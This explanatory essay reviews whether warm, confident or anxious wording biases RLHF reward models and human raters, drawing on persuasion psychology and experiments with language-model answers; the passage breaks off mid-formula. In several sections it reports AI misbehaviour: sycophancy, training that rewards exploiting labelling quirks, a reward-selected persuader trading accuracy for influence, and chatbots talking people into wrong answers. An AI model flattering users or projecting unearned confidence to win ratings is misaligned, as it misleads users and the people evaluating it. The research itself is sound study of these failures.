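# Does Emotional Tone in AI Answers Bias Reward Models and Human Raters?

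## How answers are rated, and when a preference for tone is a bias

A language model learns to write by predicting text, but that alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore have people compare the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies and researchers use similar comparisons to rank finished models.

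A rater, meaning anyone who scores answers or chooses between them, reacts to the whole answer, including its claims and its tone (the emotion, warmth and confidence of the wording). If raters favour a confident or friendly answer over an equally correct one in plainer words, that preference enters the training data along with their other preferences. Finding out whether this happens requires knowing how a choice between two answers becomes a training signal, and which preferences for tone should count as a bias.

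### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which was used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that gives an answer a single numerical score. Finally, the first model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' judgement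 affected this step only through the reward model.

The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over the recorded choices, which shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

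An invented example shows how tone can affect this arithmetic. Suppose that being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score, and that a hedge, a phrase signalling doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", subtracts 1.5. A wrong, direct answer then scores 0 and a correct, hedged one scores −0.5, so the wrong answer wins with probability σ(0.5), about 62%. Comparing answers with the same tone would not reveal this problem, because the correct answer wins 73% of the time whether both are direct or both are hedged. The wrong answer is favoured only when it is direct, the correct one is hedged, and the penalty for hedging is large enough. If the penalty were 0.2 instead of 1.5, the correct, hedged answer would win about 69% of the time.

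The recorded choice does not include the rater's reason for making it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert points out that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen. Lambert also notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers may be wrong.

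Raters also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time. When goals conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in their final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) warned that high marks from the people who supplied the training labels show only that the model has fitted those people's judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters. Training also rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and a taste for a certain tone could be one of them.

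Models increasingly do the rating. A judge model is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. It may give an answer a mark from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the appeal of judge models to cost and scale. It also reports that they match human raters more closely on pairwise choices than on marks, and that small changes to the prompt can change the verdict. Developers can use the verdicts to rank models, or use them in place of human choices as preference data, the records of which answer won. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

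For mathematics and code, developers can train a model without relying on opinion by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, so a friendly opening does not increase the reward. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes preference training as used mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify, where one would expect tone to matter most.

### Warmth, confidence and anxiety

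Tone covers several qualities that often occur together but can move ratings in different directions. Valence is how positive or negative the expressed emotion is, from cheerful to angry or fearful. Warmth is friendliness, care and encouragement towards the user. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, however likely the answer is to be right. Hedges, which some papers call weakeners, lower it, and boosters or strengtheners, such as "I'm certain that", raise it. An anxious tone is worried, fearful, apologetic or defensive. The table shows different wordings of one factual answer about when water boils on a high mountain.

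| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C. |
| Warm | Happy to help with this one! At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C. Enjoy the mountains! |
| Negative valence | Annoyingly, at 3,000 metres water boils at only about 90 °C. |
| Confident | I'm certain that at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think that at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C. |
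| Anxious | I'm so sorry, I'm really worried about letting you down here. At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C. |

Every row includes the word "about" because it is part of the claim and shows how precise the figure is. The anxious answer expresses distress without casting doubt on the temperature, since a writer can be frightened and still be entirely sure of the figure. Anxious answers often contain hedges, and if an experiment adds distress and hedges together, researchers cannot tell which one raters disliked.

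Warmth differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the user had written that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. The reply "That's what most of us learn at school, so it's an easy thing to assume! At 3,000 metres it's closer to 90 °C" is warm and accurate. "Correct, 100 °C" isn't warm, but it is sycophantic if the model agrees only because the user said so. OpenAI also separates the two in the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. It describes the intended default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a separate rule.

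### Measuring a preference for tone

The RLHF Book illustrates style with two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one says "You'll be fine" and recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and advises picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Most people would probably choose the warmer reply. But it is also twice as long, at 48 words against 24, and its advice is more specific, so we could not tell from their choice whether they liked the warmth or the advice.

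Researchers try to remove this ambiguity with counterfactual pairs: two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in one attribute only. Tone bias, as a measured quantity, is the average score difference over such pairs:

tone bias = average of [ r(prompt, answer with the tone) − r(prompt, same answer without it) ]

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives this definition for any attribute of an answer. For judges that only pick a winner, it uses the win rate instead, with a half meaning no preference. An average can hide differences between kinds of request, since warmth might raise the score on requests for comfort and lower it on requests for code. Adding warmth to a cold answer may also change the score by a different amount than removing it from a warm one.

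The simpler method is to compare the average scores of existing warm and cold answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why this misleads. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typing errors, the comparison attributes the effect of the errors to sentiment, and it can report a large effect for a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment. For this reason, researchers usually have a language model rewrite each answer in a new tone.

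Rewriting has the same weakness in a milder form, because the rewriting model makes changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should be irrelevant, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added misspellings to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6. The model had also corrected the spelling, so the two-point difference could be mistaken for an effect of the opening vowel. Their remedy is to have the model rewrite the review a second time, restoring the opening vowel, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared.

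The double rewrite cancels side effects, such as spelling corrections, that are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. The side effects of changing tone fit that description less well. Making an answer warm tends to add sentences and making it cold tends to remove them, so the length difference remains after the second rewrite. Warm phrases also add claims, such as the prediction "you'll be fine." An anxious rewrite may add warnings or leave out a detail, and it can hedge so much that the answer amounts to a refusal ("I'm really not sure, so please ask a professional"). A rater who marks such an answer down may be objecting to the missing help rather than to its tone.

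Experimenters can hold some of this constant through instructions. Wang and colleagues told their rewriting models to make minimal edits, to keep the approximate length and, in one test, to preserve whether the answer refused the request. They used rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that an effect common to all three is less likely to be an artifact of one model. They concede that they still cannot guarantee a complete separation. A study of tone needs to check the claims, the length and any refusal after the rewrite, and its result depends on how well it does so.

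### When the preference is an error

A measured difference in scores shows that tone affects them, but not whether it should. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favours it and a strong judge model disfavours it. This test works well enough for spacing errors but is less reliable for tone, because the judge may itself favour some tones over others.

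Suppose a user writes that her father died this morning and asks how to close his bank account. Two replies give identical steps, but one opens with condolences. A rater who prefers that one is not making a mistake, because comfort is part of a good answer here. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert argues more broadly that critics are wrong to treat style as superficial, because how an answer presents information is closely tied to the information itself, and a model that is more enjoyable to use provides something of value. He also grants that longer answers can feel more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. That effect differs from the preference for condolences, because an answer can feel trustworthy and still be wrong.

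Hedges are harder to classify because they can carry information. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it answers flatly and 60% of the time when it begins with "I'm not sure, but". The model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so the hedge gives readers a reason to check the answer elsewhere. A rater who marks the hedge down penalises something useful. The same penalty would be fair if the model hedged just as often on questions it always gets right. Both cases could produce the same pair of answers and the same score difference, so telling them apart requires the model's accuracy record.

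Raters make the clearest error when tone changes their judgement of fact. If they are asked only whether a statement is accurate, they should give the boiling point of water the same mark in every row of the table above. People who cannot check a claim reasonably treat confidence as evidence, since human speakers who sound sure are sometimes sure for good reason, but this does not make their marks correct. The reasoning is also weaker for language models, because developers can train them to sound more confident without making them more accurate.

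Most preference data comes from asking a vague question, such as which answer is better or more helpful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can therefore be consistent while measuring something different. People may also rate a supportive answer before its long-term effects are clear. The paper describes a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment, at the expense of what helps them over time.

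Overall ratings often don't show whether a single choice was legitimate or mistaken. It is more informative to measure how much correctness raters will give up for a tone they prefer. On a factual question, a preference for direct wording does little harm in any one comparison if it only breaks ties between equally correct answers, though training against the score can amplify the preference. A preference strong enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one, as in the invented example, is an error even if the raters sincerely hold it.

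### Choices without a preference behind them

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion on. They sort annotation responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems salient. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as careless reading. A genuine preference persists when someone repeats or rephrases the question.

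Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which the same person scored identical or very similar material more than once, out of 100. In the first, PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. In the second, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%. One annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a one-line greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 PRISM cases in which identical material received divergent scores, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and only 1 as genuine. Because these cases were picked for their inconsistency and classified by the researchers' own reading, the proportions do not show how common each type is in preference data overall. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is also an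 odder task than choosing between two substantial answers, and the researchers accept that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings lean in one direction, so averaging over many raters would not cancel them out as it would random answers. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers report that the pattern persists among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention may not explain it. They say they have not tested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

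Neither dataset isolates tone, but the argument still applies to it, because a rater with no view about the content of two answers still has to choose, and wording is one of the few differences left to notice. If such raters chose at random, the fitted score difference would be zero. But if warmth sways them slightly, so that they pick the warmer answer 55 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry formula gives warmth a score advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points. The same split would produce the same advantage if every rater had a considered preference for warmth.

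## What persuasion research says about confident, warm and anxious speakers

Psychologists were studying how a speaker's tone affects judgement decades before people began rating chatbot answers. They had participants assess witnesses, financial advisers, teachers and book reviewers, usually changing the speaker's manner while keeping the message much the same. The evidence is best for confidence, because some of those experiments also varied whether participants could find out if the speaker was right. The findings on warmth are less consistent, and studies of anxious speech rarely separate distress from doubt.

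### Confidence, and what happens when someone checks

The confidence heuristic is the mental shortcut of treating a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one. The standard evidence comes from Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving estimates more extreme than the outcomes justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence also influenced how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were.

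In MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's view, people assume by default that a confident speaker is probably right, but drop that assumption once they can compare the speaker's confidence with the speaker's record. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had already shown in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that the advantage of confidence can reverse. In their second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. Participants first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it helped participants judge how reliable the confident witness's certainty was.

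Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested directly whether the reward for confidence depends on feedback. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. Better guesses earned more tickets for a $100 prize draw. The advice named a ten-pound range and said how confident the adviser was in it, about 95% for confident advisers and about 30% for unsure ones. Each adviser was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five. Besides asking for ratings of the adviser's credibility, the researchers measured how far the advice moved people:

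weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 0.75 of the way toward the adviser's estimate. The second of the two experiments had 377 participants. After each photograph, some learned how far off the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could buy this information. The table gives the average credibility ratings for the first two groups, with higher numbers meaning more credible.

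| Feedback and adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback, adviser always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free feedback, adviser always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback, right and wrong advisers combined | 3.54 | 3.20 |

With free feedback, confidence hurt the ratings of advisers who were wrong and made no reliable difference to the ratings of those who were right. An earlier experiment with 184 participants also found that confidence hurt advisers who were wrong, but in that experiment it slightly helped those who were right. Without feedback, participants could not tell good advisers from bad ones, and confidence raised the credibility of both. Confidence had an even larger effect on what participants did. On average, they moved 0.93 of the way to the advice when the adviser was confident and 0.60 of the way when the adviser was unsure.

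In the group that could buy feedback, participants could give up one lottery ticket to check the adviser on one photograph, and they did so only about 22% of the time. They checked unsure advisers an average of 1.58 times out of five and confident ones only 0.63 times. Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and also made people less likely to discover that it was wrong. Among those who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Those who did buy it showed no such difference, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

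A rater who scores an answer and moves on is in the no-feedback condition. The score enters the preference data before any mistake comes to light, and the rater usually never learns of the mistake, so a confident wrong answer is not penalized the way confident witnesses and advisers were. Raters who could look up the answer are closer to the people who had to buy feedback, because checking takes time and a confident-sounding answer gives them less reason to check.

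### Uncertain advice from a confident adviser

However, people don't dislike every form of uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier work, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or calling one event more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, most tended to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

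In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals, ranges that show how precise an estimate is, to numerical forecasts. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

These results fit with those of Sah and colleagues if one separates doubt about the event from doubt about one's own judgment. A forecaster who knows the subject well can say "There is a 70% chance of rain," whereas "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" may make the listener wonder why this forecaster is giving advice. The unsure advisers in the weight-guessing task also used numbers, but when they gave 30% confidence in their own estimate, participants could infer that the estimate was probably wrong. For a language model, this suggests that an honest range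 or probability may hurt its credibility less than a hedge about its own knowledge. This probably doesn't hold for every question. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a probability attached to the answer would read as self-doubt.

Very high confidence can also make a speaker less credible to some people. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but only when the situation itself was uncertain. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) reports that, in a courtroom setting, expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence. Raters might react the same way to a forecast or a disputed diagnosis, but Palmeira and Heath's finding gives less reason to expect this on questions with a settled answer.

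### Warmth, competence and general impressions

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone's intentions seem good) and competence (whether the person seems able to carry them out). These judgements often aren't independent, so a friendly opening may make an answer seem more accurate as well as more likeable. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that when officers rated soldiers on separate traits, such as physique and intelligence, their ratings were far too closely correlated. He used the term "halo" for this spread of a general impression to particular qualities.

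Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students did not notice this influence. Those who disliked the instructor said that his accent and manner had put them off, but the experiment showed that their dislike had made them find those traits irritating. A rater who says they preferred the friendlier answer because it was "clearer" might therefore be sincere but wrong about the reason. However, the appeal of an accent is largely a matter of taste, and the study did not test whether warmth makes a false statement look true.

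A related idea, the affect heuristic, is that people use the feeling something gives them as a guide to its other qualities. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies and activities. Although many useful technologies are dangerous, participants tended to rate things they considered more beneficial as less risky, especially under time pressure. Telling participants that a technology had large benefits could also lower their estimate of its risk. Similarly, a reader who enjoys an answer may assume that it is accurate, particularly when reading fast. The experiment supports only the general mechanism, since participants did not judge whether statements were correct.

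There is also good evidence for the opposite pattern. Teresa Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, had people read excerpts from favourable and unfavourable book reviews. They liked the negative reviewers less but considered them more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. Amabile varied something closer to valence than to warmth, because the reviewers were harsh about a book and not about the reader. A model could criticise a user's business plan severely while being kind to the user, and we can't tell from her experiment whether the kindness would make the model seem less credible.

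Comparison may also affect how people judge warmth and competence. In *Fundamental Dimensions of Social Judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) described two groups to participants and made one look more competent. Participants then tended to see the less competent group as warmer, the reverse of a halo effect. Judging groups is very different from rating paragraphs, but raters also tend to see their options side by side. Warmth could make one answer seem better in every way, or it could make the cooler answer beside it seem more expert.

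### Nervous and hesitant speech

Much of the research on hesitant speech comes from courtrooms. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978) compared the same testimony in a "powerless" style, with many hedges, hesitations and intensifiers such as "very", and a more direct "powerful" style. Participants found the direct witness more credible, whether they heard the testimony or read it. The written version makes the study more relevant to chatbots than most, but the powerless style combines several features, and a witness may use all of them without being anxious.

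Experiments on speakers' voices address nervousness more directly. Miller and Hewgill (1964) added repetitions and "uh"s to a recorded speech, and listeners rated the speaker as less competent as the interruptions increased. Their ratings of his trustworthiness fell less. Apple, Streeter and Krauss (1979), in *Effects of Pitch and Speech Rate on Personal Attributions*, electronically altered recordings of men answering questions. Listeners judged the men to be more nervous and less truthful in the higher-pitched versions, although the words were identical.

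Visible discomfort can improve other judgements of a speaker, such as trustworthiness. Feinberg, Willer and Keltner (2012), in *Flustered and Faithful*, found that people trusted and wanted to cooperate with others who showed embarrassment, apparently because it suggested concern for social rules. An anxious answer might likewise seem well-meaning but incompetent, so its rating would depend on what the rater was asked to judge.

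These studies give some reason to expect that people will rate anxious answers lower, mainly on perceived competence, but the cause is unclear. Text has no pitch or stammering, and none of these experiments tests written distress without hedges.

### Arguments from chatbots

Researchers can tell the same chatbot to argue from feeling in one conversation and from facts in another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement out of 100. Each model followed one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points on average compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved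 it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. So did deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. In the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims do not seem to explain the added persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model asked for many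 facts runs short of true ones.

One part of the study closely resembles preference training. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, had a chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open models without a developer's own training, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the reward model scored replies only on how much they were likely to change people's opinions.

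Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to separating warmth from evidence. Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot tried to talk them out of it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 participants, the standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A version instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking believers in a 9/11 plot to think of the victims. It built as much rapport as the standard version but lowered belief by 3.8 points. A third version, told to inform rather than persuade, was much less warm but lowered belief by 11.6 points. Across these conversations, using facts and sources was associated with larger changes in belief, while rapport had essentially no association with belief change.

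That is strong evidence that warmth isn't needed to change a belief, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, and Costello and colleagues did not test a warmer-than-usual chatbot. The small preference for warmth imagined earlier, 55 choices in 100, could easily go unnoticed in an experiment of this size.

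Researchers disagree about expressed confidence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer two-option quiz questions for money while a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one option. People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. Based on the wording of the messages, the researchers suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. Its influence also weakened over repeated questions, which would be expected if people slowly learned that its confidence was unreliable.

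*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people, again on political issues. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, though it used fewer boosters and hedges than the humans, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. Limiting it to human message lengths and typing speeds cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Both accounts rest partly on correlations, and the tasks differ. A short exchange about a quiz question leaves less room for evidence than a 14-minute political discussion, so conviction may matter more in the quiz exchange.

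The same researchers found that people were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

Emotional appeals look better when the aim is action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that encouraged people to sign real petitions. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for gaining signatures, adding 16 percentage points. The others, one of which aimed to stir emotion, added about 20 on average, and a combination of all of them added nearly 24. The differences between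 strategies were small, so the study only modestly supports emotional appeals, but it shows that a technique's rank can depend on what researchers ask people to do.

### How far this applies to raters

How people rate an answer can differ from whether they believe it. Sah and colleagues measured both an adviser's perceived credibility and actual influence, and the two correlated at only 0.44 in their first experiment and 0.20 in their second. A participant could give a cocky adviser a low rating and still follow the advice. The chatbot studies mostly measure belief, so their finding that rapport had no effect is weak evidence about ratings. People may prefer a warm answer even if it persuades them no better than a cold one, but testing this requires experiments on ratings of model answers.

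Raters also probably have less incentive than study participants to look past tone. Participants who guessed weights or answered quizzes could win money by being right, and many still relied on confidence. A contractor who rates answers generally has no use for them and loses nothing by choosing a wrong one, unless the employer checks. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults ordinarily discredited speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but they were worse at this while doing a second task. A rater with a long queue may also have little attention left for comparing confidence with accuracy.

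Showing raters two answers together can help them catch errors if the answers contradict each other, because at least one must be wrong and a conscientious rater has a reason to check. If the answers agree, the comparison gives no such reason, and wording may decide the choice. The work on financial advisers applies fairly directly here, since its participants also compared two sources. The reversal that Tenney and colleagues found is less likely, because it depended on knowing the same witness's record, and raters often don't know which model wrote an answer. A model's earlier confident mistake therefore need not count against it later. Only a mistake visible within the answer, such as a sum that doesn't add up, could have a similar effect.

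Findings about human speakers also may not apply to machines. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same kind of conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This gives some reason to think the findings carry over for arguments based on evidence, but it doesn't show whether people give a machine's warmth or nervousness the same weight as a person's.

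The findings about the number of claims are another reason to keep the claims constant when rewriting an answer in a new tone. For answers that differ only in confidence, the advice experiments suggest that raters who do not check will favour the confident version whether it is right or wrong, while raters who know the subject or look it up will penalise that version when it is wrong.

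## Experiments on how tone changes human ratings of model answers

The advice experiments mostly used human or fictional speakers. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a similar test on answers written by language models and asked crowdworkers to look for mistakes in them. These 2023 models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the raters' behaviour is more likely to be similar today.

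### Missed errors in assertive answers

The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers changed the tone with instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more made the language simpler or more complex, and some answers had no added instruction. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and how complex the answers were.

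An instruction about tone can also change how accurate a model is, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table shows how many answers each group judged to contain a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Errors found by raters | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, defensive and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
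| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters flagged cautious answers three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious ones. The experiment did not hold correctness fixed, but the difference in accuracy cannot explain the raters' verdict because it favored the cautious answers.

However, the researchers checked only 300examples, or about 60 for each of the five instructions. The percentages in the last column are therefore based on roughly 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, and chance could have produced some of their ordering. The researchers could also see the tone of the answers they were checking, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. The general pattern that raters miss more errors in assertive answers is more certain than the exact size of the effect.

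Raters were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and also had to look for six other kinds of error. They therefore had a reason not to check, as participants did in the weight-guessing study. The error counts don't show whether raters failed to look up facts in the assertive answers or looked them up and missed the mistakes.

A general bad impression may also have contributed. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Raters marked these answers as irrelevant and also reported more factual errors in them, although a mismatched answer should be no more likely to contain false statements. Thorndike's officers similarly let one impression affect their ratings of every trait. A rater annoyed by a timid answer might likewise conclude that it is wrong.

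### Assertiveness and overall quality

Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Different people gave the two sets of scores. The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since raters may like assertive language or may hear a good answer as assertive. The wording of the question may also have raised the correlation, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and a good answer is persuasive for reasons unrelated to tone.

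The hidden instructions give better evidence of cause because the researchers chose which answers received them. Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers with no instruction. But the cautious instruction changed much more than tone. The share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and in the earlier part of the study a refusal lowered the quality score more than any other fault. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors.

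In one published example, Cohere's Command 52B model was asked how to make sloe gin. With no added instruction, it gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, its answer included a disclaimer that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how people make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably score that answer lower for its content, regardless of its tone. The instructions also changed the answers' sentiment, as measured by an automatic classifier, so the experiment did not separate valence from expressed confidence.

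Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given level of quality, raters judged Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat the most assertive model and Cohere's Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using answers the model generated during training, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without that step. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. It does suggest that a model can receive high ratings without sounding especially confident.

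### Relying on an answer from its opening words

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of changing content by leaving the answer out. Participants saw a hard question about a country's capital and only the first words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. Twenty-five people each made this choice for 106 questions.

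In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on a model called Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply began with a booster, such as "I'm certain". When the reply began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on those with boosters. Participants therefore treated an answer with no sign of doubt as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues also found a bias against hedges in human preference labels and in one reward model's scores.

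Whether people should react this way depends on how often hedged answers are right. Zhou and colleagues also ran three scored versions of the game with new participants. In these, relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost a point if he was wrong, while looking up the answer earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, then:

expected score from relying = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

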